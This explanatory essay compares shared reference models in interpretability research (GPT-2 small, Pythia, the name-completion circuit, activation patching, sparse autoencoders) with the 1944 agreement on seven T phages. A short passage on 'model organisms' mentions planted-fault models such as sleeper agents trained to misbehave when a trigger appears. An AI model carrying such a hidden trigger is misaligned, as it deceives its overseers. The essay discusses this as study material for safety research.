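# Shared reference models in interpretability research and the T-phage agreement of 1944

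## What a shared reference model is and why researchers want one

Interpretability research is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they turn an input into an output. Training produces a network's rules in the form of millions or billions of numbers, so anyone who wants to know how a language model finishes a sentence has to run experiments on its parts. A good deal of this work has gone into the same few networks, among them GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the Pythia suite from the research group EleutherAI. A shared reference model is a network like these, which many researchers choose to study so that their results concern the same object. Biologists made a similar choice in 1944, when the physicist Max Delbrück persuaded researchers who worked on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to concentrate on seven of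 them and one bacterial host. The shared viruses made it possible to compare results between laboratories, according to *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*.

Both choices address a practical problem. Suppose one laboratory reports that a language model retrieves facts about landmarks in its middle layers, and another laboratory looks for this and doesn't find it. If they studied different models, the models may differ, one team may have made a mistake, or the two may have measured different things under the same name. Nobody can tell which from the two reports alone, so somebody has to repeat one of the experiments on the other laboratory's model. If both teams had used the same model, they could have ruled out the first explanation from the start.

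A shared object also saves work. A biologist who picks mice over gerbils gets cages, feed and trained staff, plus a literature in which someone has probably already explained an unexpected protein in a sample. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same two points about neural networks: researchers can check new results against earlier ones and build up experimental tools for an object that doesn't change.

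### Transformers, weights and circuits

The networks in question are nearly all transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Heads and blocks do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, so that

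vector after the layer = vector before + outputs of the heads + output of the feed-forward block.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the additions are important for interpretability because they make the final vector a sum, which lets a researcher work out how much each head and block contributed directly to any token's score.

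A circuit is a small set of these components that together carry out a particular task. One well-known example completes repeated patterns and needs two attention heads, one in an early layer and one in a later layer. Say a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and now reaches "Mrs" again. The early head has already stored, at the position of "Okafor", the information that "Mrs" came just before it. The later head, working at the second "Mrs", uses that information to find "Okafor" and raises its score as the next word.

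Two transformers with the same design differ in their weights, the numbers learned during training. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them over many steps, and researchers can save copies along the way, called checkpoints. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so training with a different seed and everything else unchanged produces a model with different weights.

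The claims a reference model can support depend on its checkpoints and seeds. *ExpertLens* (2025) compared Pythia models of three sizes at seven checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000. Every Pythia model was trained on the same data in the same order, so the comparison could vary size and length of training without also changing the data. A finding about a model trained from one seed may not hold for other models trained with the same recipe. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied a release of repeated training runs of the language model BERT, recommends judging a recipe by its average behaviour over seeds, which a researcher who has only GPT-2 small cannot do.

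### Activation patching on one sentence

The standard way to find out which components belong to a circuit is activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and see whether the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome".

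The experimenter picks a second sentence that differs only in what is being studied, in this case "The Louvre is in". They run the model on this sentence and save the output of, say, every feed-forward block. Then they run the model on the Colosseum sentence, but replace the block's output at one layer with the saved output from that layer. If the model is now more likely to predict "Paris", that layer carries some information about which landmark the sentence names. The experimenter repeats this for each layer.

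As an example of the scoring, suppose that without patching, the logit for Rome is 5 points higher than the logit for Paris on the Colosseum sentence and 5 points lower on the Louvre sentence. The gap between the two sentences is 10 points. If a patch at layer 9 puts Paris ahead by 2 on the Colosseum sentence, the output has moved 7 of the 10 points, an effect of 0.7. A patch at layer 3 that changes nothing scores 0.

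A positive result identifies only some of the components involved. Both sentences are in English and concern a landmark's location, so the patch cannot reveal components that handle English or location. To find where the model represents the language, Heimersheim and Nanda would patch from an Italian version of the sentence. Putting Louvre activity into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer "Rome", while putting Colosseum activity into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, breaking one has no visible effect. If both are needed, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back.

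### Sparse autoencoders

Patching locates a component but does not reveal what its activity means. Single neurons are a poor guide, because most respond to several apparently unrelated things. One explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions to put them in, so that features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to pull them apart. It takes a vector h from inside the model and computes

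z = σ(E h + b),  ĥ = D z + c.

E is the encoder, a matrix that turns h into a much longer list z. The function σ sets most of z to zero, leaving the sparse code, which records the few features active at this point in the text and how strongly each is active. The decoder D uses these features to build ĥ, an approximation of the original vector h. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping the number of active features small. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 with a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency.

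### Sharing the object, the instrument or the procedure

An SAE is a separate tool trained to analyze a model, so two laboratories can study the same model with different SAEs. They can also use the same SAE on the same model in different ways. The model, the SAE and the way it is used are three distinct things to share, and it is easy to overestimate how comparable results are when laboratories share only the model.

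A shared model can help researchers find out whether their results disagree because they used different tools. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features on a small Pythia model and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B. Earlier work on GPT-2 had put the overlap above 90%, but with SAEs that had smaller dictionaries and a different rule for deciding which features stay active. Because GPT-2 is open to anyone, Paulo and Belrose could train both types of SAE on it. The older type did overlap more, so at least part of the disagreement came from the SAEs. Finding this out took extra experiments and could not have been done by comparing the published figures.

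The procedure can matter just as much. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) re-examined an influential finding that GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts mainly in its early and middle feed-forward blocks. The original experiment disrupted the landmark's name by adding random noise to its vectors. With that method, Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak around layer 16. When they used the same weights but swapped in another landmark's name, the peak hardly stood out; noise gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend the swap, but they do not call the noise results an illusion.

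This slip in method was not isolated. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared how seven published studies disabled parts of a model, using six points such as what to disable and what to put in its place. No two studies agreed on all six. They conclude that a circuit's score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit.

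Animal researchers have already had to standardise more than the animal so that laboratories can repeat one another's experiments. The geographer Gail Davies distinguishes standardising the mouse, by breeding for particular genes, from standardising cage sizes, husbandry and operating protocols.

The phage agreement standardised what researchers studied, namely seven viruses and the bacterium they grow in. The habit of studying GPT-2 small also gives researchers a common object, but each team uses its own methods. With Pythia, researchers share the training history too, since the data, their order and the checkpoints are all public. With TinyStories, a set of very small models trained on simple children's stories, they also share the training text. Planted-behaviour models are deliberately trained to have a known and usually unwanted behaviour, so their makers know what an investigator ought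 to find. Released sets of SAEs standardise the instrument, but only for the models they were made for. Researchers have standardised procedure least. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) comes closest, as it scores competing methods on set tasks in four chosen models, including GPT-2 small, and keeps a public leaderboard.

### Two meanings of "model organism"

Researchers often call both reference models and planted-behaviour models "model organisms", and the shared name hides a real difference.

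In biology, a model organism is a species or strain, such as the fruit fly, the mouse or the weed *Arabidopsis*, that scientists study in depth to learn about others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) dates the term's official standing to a list the US National Institutes of Health drew up in 2000. It also describes an influential account by Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, in which a model organism needs a representational scope (the range of other species to which results extend) and a representational target (the phenomena it stands in for). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses "model organism" in this sense in discussing which network should be interpretability's fruit fly. It reports that researchers have not agreed on one.

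AI safety researchers more often use "model organism" to mean a model built with a chosen fault so that they can study the fault. The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building such models, and the name stuck. Biologists call an animal that lacks one gene a knockout, and use it to learn what the gene normally does. They call an animal bred or altered to have an illness resembling a human one a disease model. AI has counterparts to both. Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930, is a sort of knockout, and so is a model whose makers left out the training to refuse harmful requests. "Sleeper agents", trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, are disease models. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* instead sorts them by purpose into models built to be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle, models that show how a fault could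 arise in realistic training, and models built to embody a fault directly.

Few of the AI models called "model organisms" fit the older biological sense of the term. Google's Gemma series is the clearest example of one that does. Google trained it in the ordinary way, and researchers study it in depth in the hope that the results carry over to other model families. GPT-2 small and Pythia also seem to fit. TinyStories models are closer to knockouts, because their training leaves out so much of ordinary text.

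The distinction affects what a result is evidence for. A circuit found in Gemma is some evidence about other models trained in similar ways. Finding a planted fault shows that a method can find a fault planted in that way, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that success depends heavily on how the trainers planted the fault.

One objection applies even to the older sense. According to the encyclopedia's entry, neural networks probably cannot be model organisms for human or animal minds, because they share no ancestry with living creatures that would indicate which ones a result should extend to. The philosopher Hardalupas would class them with what biologists call Krogh organisms, which are chosen because they make one problem easy to study, as the squid's giant nerve fibre did for nerve signals. The objection is weaker when a network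 stands for other networks, which share its architecture and much of its training method. But two transformers resemble each other because engineers reused a design, which they can drop within a year, so the relationship is looser than common descent.

### What to ask of a shared object

So the value of a shared object of study depends partly on who chose it and how. Researchers who agree on a model can weigh alternatives, while those who use one out of habit may have started with it only because it was free to download at the time. The value also depends on what the choice held fixed, since the patching experiments show that identical weights do not guarantee comparable results. Finally, it depends on whether later studies build on earlier ones, which may not happen even when fifty papers use the same model.

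The hardest question about a shared reference model is which other models it can represent. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) likens GPT-2 small to the white mice on which scientists test vaccines. It argues that researchers can control the model's training precisely, and that its architecture is typical enough that results should transfer easily to most language models. It also counts the model's small size as an advantage, because a stronger model might pass a test by memory and hide the preference that the experimenter wants to see. *MIB* includes GPT-2 small in its benchmark but warns that, because it is smaller and less capable, it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. A common architecture isn't enough to settle this disagreement, so researchers have to look for the same mechanism in the larger models.

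## The 1944 agreement on seven phages and one host

A phage multiplies by infecting a bacterium, which bursts about half an hour later and releases some 200 new phages. Sewage is full of phages, so new kinds are easy to find, and until 1944 most people in the field worked on phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), part of a memoir of Delbrück, this habit made it almost impossible to build up a body of comparable knowledge. The electron microscopist Thomas Anderson, who worked with Delbrück in the early 1940s, remembered three of Delbrück's papers as an island of logic in a "mud-flat of conflicting reports" (National Academy of Sciences, *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group*, 1993).

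Even two people with the same phage could get different results. Around the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who was studying phages in New York. Delbrück wanted to work on a staphylococcus phage that a researcher named Krueger had described. Krueger had warned him not to count it the ordinary way, by the clear spots it makes on a plate of bacteria, but to use Krueger's own complicated method. Luria had got the same phage from Krueger and had been counting spots all along. Looking back in 1973, he thought the complicated method partly explained Krueger's strange results.

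Delbrück and Luria mostly ignored the older literature. According to an article from Caltech, they set aside 25 years of other people's results and began again.

### What a one-step growth experiment measures

Delbrück and Emory Ellis published the standard way to measure phage growth, the one-step growth experiment, in 1939. The experimenter mixes phages with bacteria, waits a few minutes for the phages to attach, then dilutes the mixture so heavily that phages released later will rarely meet another bacterium. Every few minutes they spread a sample on a plate covered with bacteria. Each infected cell, and each phage still loose in the liquid, clears one round spot, called a plaque. The plaque count stays flat at first. It climbs when the infected cells burst, then levels off because the new phages have nothing left to infect. The time from infection to bursting is the latent period. The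 average number of phages that an infected cell releases is the burst size, and the experimenter calculates it as

burst size = (final count − loose phages) / (first count − loose phages).

Experimenters can easily forget the loose phages, and the size of the resulting error depends on the phage. Delbrück's 1944 summer report for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory gave figures for the phages now called T2 and T5. Within five minutes, 85% of T2 had attached to bacteria, but only 15% of T5. Suppose the first count for T5 is 100 plaques, from 15 infected cells and 85 loose phages. Delbrück put T5's burst size at about 300, so the final count would be 4,585. An experimenter who ignores the loose phages divides 4,585 by 100 and reports a burst size of 46. The same mistake with T2, whose true burst size was 130, gives 111. If one laboratory accounted for loose phages and another did not, they could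 therefore report fairly similar burst sizes for T2 but differ more than sixfold on T5.

Plates can also undercount loose phages. An infected cell nearly always makes a plaque, because it releases so many phages, but a single loose phage may not. If half of the loose phages fail to make a plaque, the burst looks half its real size. Ellis and Delbrück used the statistics of random sampling to estimate how many fail, according to a memoir from the National Academies Press.

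Phage growth also depends on the host strain and the growing conditions. Subedi and Barr, in *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, measured a burst of about 190 for T4 on *E. coli* strain B and 109 on the related strain K-12. T4 also attaches differently to the two strains because it can use an outer-membrane protein on K-12 that strain B lacks. Temperature and medium matter because the phage depends on the cell's machinery, which runs slowly in cool or nutrient-poor broth. The density of the bacteria can also matter. In the summer of 1945 A. H. Doermann, who worked with Delbrück, was trying to explain why dense cultures infected with T2, T4 or T6 took hours longer to clear than expected from the latent period, even when every cell was infected.

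One variable laboratories did not have to match was the number of phage particles infecting each cell. Delbrück infected cells with several particles of T4 or T5 at once and found the same latent period and burst size as with one. Earlier experiments had the same result for T1, T2 and T7.

A burst size that one laboratory measured with its own phage, host and broth could differ from another laboratory's figure for half a dozen reasons. Sharing the phage and the host removes only two of them. For example, Delbrück's 1944 figure for T4's burst size on strain B was about 300, well above the 190 that Subedi and Barr measured on a strain of the same name. Nobody can now say how much of the gap comes from the broth, the bacteria or the counting. Zhang and Nanda had a similar problem with GPT-2 XL.

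### The terms of the agreement

Delbrück's solution was to have everyone work on the same material. Under an agreement later called the "phage treaty", researchers would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which infect strain B of *Escherichia coli*. The National Academy of Sciences memoir mentions no other terms, such as a medium, temperature or density of bacteria, though later retellings sometimes add standardised experimental conditions.

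That addition has some basis. In the reports of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945), Phyllis Margaretten, a graduate student from Illinois, writes of "our standard conditions of plating" and of agar made with twice the standard amount of broth. So Delbrück's circle had a standard procedure within a year of the agreement. It looks more like a laboratory custom than a term of the agreement, though, and it probably spread through teaching. Delbrück gave the first summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor in July and August 1945, to six students. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. Three of the nine laboratory periods were spent on one-step growth experiments. The course then ran every summer for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. Of the roughly 130 who took it in the first ten years, at least 30 became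 recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

The 1944 agreement was less formal than the word "treaty" suggests. Delbrück's report from that summer lists the seven viruses and the host but doesn't mention any agreement. Luria still called his two phages α and γ in *Mutations of Bacterial Viruses*, published in January 1945, although he may have written the paper before the new names were settled. The agreement also didn't stop anyone from looking at other phages. Students on Delbrück's course isolated a new one from faeces in their first laboratory period.

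Nobody could enforce the terms, but the field was so small that there was little need to. Delbrück, Luria and the microbiologist Alfred Hershey formed the core of the phage group, and Delbrück's first phage meeting, in 1947, drew eight people. One energetic person could persuade most of the others by letter and conversation, and most newcomers learned phage research from him or his friends.

### Demerec and Fano's resistant bacteria

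The agreement used existing phages. T1, T2 and T7 already had an extensive literature in 1944. T3, T4, T5 and T6 were recent additions, and Delbrück worked with samples of them from the collection of Milislav Demerec, the geneticist who directed the Laboratory. Demerec and Ugo Fano described the plaques that the seven phages make. Their larger contribution, in a 1945 paper, was sorting the phages by the bacteria that resist them.

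Demerec and Fano sorted the seven phages by cross-resistance. They spread a very large number of strain B bacteria on a plate with a very large number of particles of one phage, such as T1. The phage killed nearly all the bacteria, but a few mutants survived and grew into colonies. They then purified individual colonies and tested each against all seven phages. If most or all of the mutants that resisted T1 also resisted T5, the two phages belonged to the same cross-resistance group. They found four groups: T1 with T5; T2 alone; T6 alone; and T3, T4 and T7 together.

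Delbrück ran similar tests at Vanderbilt University in Nashville and got the same groups, except for a possible link between T2 and T6. Even a small result like this was hard to get before the agreement. Because both laboratories had tested the same seven viruses and host, the one discrepancy stood out and researchers could follow it up.

Demerec and Fano also introduced a notation for the mutants, which Joseph Reynolds used in the summer of 1945. B/4,3, for example, is a mutant of B selected with T4 that also resists T3. To test Demerec and Fano's claim that the mutations are independent of one another, Reynolds built up a strain with five successive mutations, B/4,3/2/5,1/7/6, that resisted all seven phages. The mutations mostly occurred as they do in the original strain. Just before its last mutation, the strain resisted every T phage except T6, so other people could use it to check an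 unlabelled tube for T6, provided they had the same seven phages.

### Seven names, about four kinds of virus

Delbrück also classified the phages with blood serum. An animal injected with a phage makes antibodies that disable the phage, and if serum containing those antibodies also disables a second phage, the two are probably related. The serum tests also gave four groups, but different ones: T1; T5; T2, T4 and T6; and T3 and T7. The table combines his 1944 figures with the genome sizes in *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*.

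| Serum group | Phage | Latent period (minutes) | Burst size | Attached within 5 minutes | Genome (thousand base pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T1 | 13 | 200 | 50% | 48 |
| B | T5 | 40 | about 300 | 15% | 121 |
| C | T2 | 21 | 130 | 85% | 164 |
| C | T4 | close to T6 | about 300 | 90% | 169 |
| C | T6 | 25.5 | 200–300 | 80% | 169 |
| D | T3 | 16 | about 300 | 50% | 38 |
| D | T7 | 13 | about 300 | 60% | 40 |

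Bacterial resistance and serum tests group T4 differently. Bacteria that resist T4 tend to resist T3 and T7, which make large plaques, but serum tests group it with T2 and T6, which make small plaques, as T4 does. Delbrück could show that the two methods gave different groupings, although some people had asserted that the groupings were essentially the same. He had applied both methods to the same viruses, so the difference could not be due to the material. He noticed that plaque size and growth matched the serum groups, and he left open what resistance measured.

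German, DeGiulio and colleagues (2024) note in *The TolC and Lipopolysaccharide-Specific Escherichia coli Bacteriophage TLS* that T1 and T5 attach to the same protein on the surface of the bacterium. A bacterium that loses this protein becomes resistant to both phages, however distantly they are related. Cross-resistance therefore seems to depend on how a phage enters the cell rather than on its ancestry.

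DNA sequencing supports the serum grouping of T2, T4 and T6. Subedi and Barr found their DNA more than 96% alike, though this figure slightly overstates the resemblance because it compares only the stretches that line up. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* (Petrov, Ratnayaka and colleagues, 2010) reports T4 counterparts for 232 of T2's 269 genes and 228 of T6's 270, or about 85%. By either measure, the three are closely related. The odd-numbered phages differ widely in genome size, from 38,000 to 121,000 base pairs, and have simpler tails that do not contract. T3 and T7 fell into one serum group and have genomes of nearly the same size, although similar size is weak evidence of kinship.

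As a sample of the phages that infect *E. coli*, then, the seven are equivalent to about four. Delbrück found another sign of this in 1945. When two different phages attack one bacterium, usually only one of them multiplies. He had suitable bacteria for testing 16 of the 21 possible pairs. In nearly all of these, one phage excluded the other completely or almost completely. The exceptions were T2 with T4 and T4 with T6. About 3% of the bacteria attacked by T4 and T6 released both phages.

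The set was also biased towards phages that are easy to work with. Margaretten took a new phage from a faecal sample and spent her summer trying to grow it reliably. It made no plaques without salt, and if she poured the agar slightly too thin, it made none unless she doubled the broth. In liquid culture with only broth and salt, it never cleared the bacteria, so she had to collect her stock by washing plates. Serum tests suggested that it was not closely related to any T phage. She remarked that the usual laboratory strains might be convenient because investigators are likely to discard difficult ones early. All seven T phages kill the cells they infect, and none can lie dormant inside them.

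Within the set, researchers worked mostly on T2 and T4, according to Caltech. T1 got the least attention, and German and colleagues think this is probably because it survives drying, so it can drift around a laboratory and destroy other cultures. Subedi and Barr were still wary of this when they tested a set of T phages that a laboratory in Adelaide had stored in 1972, and they left the T1 vials shut. Neglecting T1 had some scientific downside, because it differs from the others in a way that might have been interesting. It is the only one of the seven without an apparent gene for DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, and most likely uses the bacterium's.

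### From T2 to T4

Some of the best-known results in molecular biology came from experiments with these phages. In 1943, before the agreement, Luria and Delbrück used strain B and the phage later named T1 to show that bacteria become resistant by spontaneous mutation. In 1952, Hershey and Martha Chase used T2 in an experiment that provided key evidence that genes are made of DNA. In 1961, Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and others used T4 to show that the genetic code is read three bases at a time.

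Most of the early work centred on T2. The change from T2 to T4 in that list reflects a general shift among researchers, which Petrov and colleagues attribute largely to two projects that happened to use T4.

Hershey found mutants of T2, one of the shared phages, that cleared dense cultures without the delay that had puzzled Doermann. By 1945 the group had similar mutants of T4 and T6. Researchers later labelled them r, for rapid lysis. In the mid-1950s Seymour Benzer crossed large numbers of r mutants of T4 and mapped the order of the mutations inside two neighbouring genes, at a finer scale than anyone had managed before.

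For the other project, Richard Epstein, Robert Edgar and their collaborators built a collection of mutants in the early 1960s. A phage with a broken essential gene cannot reproduce, so researchers ordinarily cannot keep it for study. The group got around this with mutations that kill the phage only under some conditions. Temperature-sensitive mutants grow at lower temperatures but not at higher ones. Amber mutants grow only on bacterial strains that make up for the defect. A researcher could breed a mutant under conditions where it grew, switch to conditions where it didn't, and see at what stage the infection broke down. The collection covered a large share of T4's essential genes, and its makers gave the mutants to anyone who asked.

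After that, a newcomer had good reason to pick T4. A laboratory that took it up could start with other people's mutants and compare results with theirs, instead of having to make its own mutants of T2. Each new study of a T4 gene gave the next laboratory another reason to choose it. Using the collection and comparisons with T2, T6 and wild relatives, researchers worked out in detail how T4 copies its DNA, switches its genes on and builds its particles.

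The 1944 agreement treated all seven phages equally, and no later agreement chose T4 over T2. T4 stood out because of the material that people later made for it and gave away. Switching from T2 to T4 also took little work. The two are so similar that researchers had been discussing the T-even phages as if they were one organism, and much of what they had learned about T2 also applied to T4. This similarity makes the seven a poor sample of phages, but it was useful here. If T4's closest relative in the set had been T1, researchers would have had to start again or give up Epstein and Edgar's mutants.

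T4 became the standard for describing its relatives, and researchers often used the same bacteria to find them. In the summer of 1964 an undergraduate, Rosina Berry, isolated about 60 phages from sewage works on Long Island for a doctoral project on how T2, T4 and T6 had diverged. Petrov and colleagues list B/5 as the host for the T4 relatives among these phages. In Demerec and Fano's notation, B/5 means strain B with resistance to T5.

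## GPT-2 small and the circuit for completing a name

GPT-2 small became a reference model without any agreement. OpenAI released it in February 2019 as the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, and held back the larger ones for some months over worries about misuse. Anyone could download the weights. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, few enough that a researcher can test all 144 heads one by one, and even every pair. It also runs on ordinary hardware. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) put 300 prompts through it on a laptop in about ten minutes and recorded the activity of 24,576 SAE features for each prompt.

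They built few of their tools themselves. The SAE came from a set that Joseph Bloom had released for GPT-2 small, a public website already described the SAE's features, and a free software library gave access to the model's internals. Tutorials often use the same model, so newcomers learn the methods on it and then have a reason to keep using it. T4 overtook T2 in a similar way, because people made mutants of it and gave them away.

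The task, too, was borrowed from Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who worked out in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. By their account, most earlier work had either explained simple behaviour in small models or described complicated behaviour in larger ones only in outline. They defended studying one task in one model so closely by comparing it to biology, where model organisms "enable discoveries valuable beyond a specific species". Moghadasi and Ghaderi now call the task the canonical interpretability benchmark for GPT-2 small. Developers score automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit found in 2022, and some AI systems have memorised it.

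### How the model arrives at "Mary"

The model should finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Its logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name's average probability was only 49%, because words other than names can also follow "to".

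A simple rule solves the task: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit carries out this rule. A head "attends" to an earlier word when it takes most of its information from that word's position.

The first step happens at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend to the first "John" and add a signal to the vector at the second "John" that the word has occurred before, and where. Some induction heads, the later heads in the pair that completes "Mrs Okafor", add the same signal indirectly. An earlier head has stored at "went" that "John" came just before it, so the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went".

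Next, S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject, here John) at the final "to" attend to the second "John" and bring the signal to the "to" position. There it changes what the last group of heads attends to.

That group is the name-mover heads, which also act at the token "to". Without the signal from the S-inhibition heads, they might attend to any of the names. The signal steers them away from both occurrences of "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output, which raises the logit for "Mary".

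Most of the information passed from the second "John" to the end of the sentence is about position rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues checked this by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with activity from sentences in which the position signal differed. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, compared with less than 8% when they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same place.

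They found all these heads by working backwards from the output with a variant of activation patching they called path patching. Path patching changes a head's output for only one chosen receiver, rather than for everything that comes later as ordinary patching does, so it can separate heads that write the answer directly from heads that act through others. The replacement activity came from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is repeated. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed the output directly towards the right name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 controlled what those three attended to, and heads in earlier layers provided input to those four.

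Two findings did not fit the simple rule. First, two heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculates that this hedges the prediction, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Second, when the team disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Of the eight strongest backups the team identified, only four closely resemble the regular name movers. The team guesses that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

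The full circuit has 26 heads: three name movers, eight backup name movers, two negative name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and nine that help detect the repeated name.

### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways, which later researchers have both used and disputed. To run the circuit C alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with three unrelated names. They then compared the circuit's average logit difference, F(C), with the whole model's, F(M).

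The first test, faithfulness, measures how close the circuit's performance is to the model's. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still be missing half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and either one is enough. A circuit that contains only one of them will look perfect. The test of completeness catches this by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, then measuring

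incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If K is the mechanism that the researcher found, removing it makes the circuit fail while the model still works. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the gap between the published circuit and the model stayed small. When they searched for the most damaging set, adding one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The sets they found mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what those heads had in common.

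The third test, minimality, checks whether every head is needed. Removing each head, after first removing a suitable set of other heads, changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a smaller circuit, without the backups and negative name movers, that was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but under the targeted search both circuits did about equally badly. The investigation also left out the feed-forward blocks. The model can still do the task without any single block after the first layer, but not if all the blocks are disabled. The list of 26 heads is therefore better as a record of which heads take part than as an account of the whole computation.

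The circuit implies that the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, so repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not cause the errors by itself. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

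### New tools on a known circuit

Other researchers found more circuits in GPT-2 small, including ones for completing a range of years with a later year and for choosing a gendered pronoun. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to study how the model tracks brackets and found a feature that is active on words inside square brackets. An opening bracket switches the feature on and a closing bracket suppresses it, both mainly through a single head in layer 1.

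Researchers have also used the name-completion circuit to test methods, because they already know something about what a method should find there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* to expose a fault in a finer kind of activation patching, which replaces only the part of a component's activity that lies along one direction, to try to find where the model stores a piece of information. The patch can change the model's answer as expected even when the model doesn't use that direction.

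Their smallest example is a network that outputs its own input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃.

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output, because h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂ is zero for every input. Suppose an experimenter patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from an input of 5 into an input of 3. The hidden units become 4, 1 and 3, and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch has used the difference in h₁, which does not affect the output, to switch on h₂. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that this direction is where the network stores its input.

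The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward block in layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Replacing all of the block's activity did not push the model towards the wrong name. Yet patching a single direction inside it, found by an automatic search, removed 46.7% of the logit difference. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of that direction with no connection to the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the vector that passes from layer 8 to layer 9. Patching it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and most of the effect remained after they removed a similar part of this direction. In a model nobody had studied, researchers would have had much less reason to doubt the 46.7% result.

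Newer tools mostly confirm the heads, but it is unclear whether the model does the task in one way or two. Ge and colleagues broke the circuit into SAE features and found that these matched the published name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. They compared "When Mary and John went to the store" with "When John and Mary went to the store", both followed by "John gave the bag to". The heads were the same for both orders, but the features were completely different. When Mary comes second, the model marks her name as the one after "and", and the final "to" retrieves the name with that mark. When she comes first, the model marks her as a likely main topic, and the repeated "John" suppresses the search for the name after "and". This account rests on one worked example for each order, and Ge and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other inputs.

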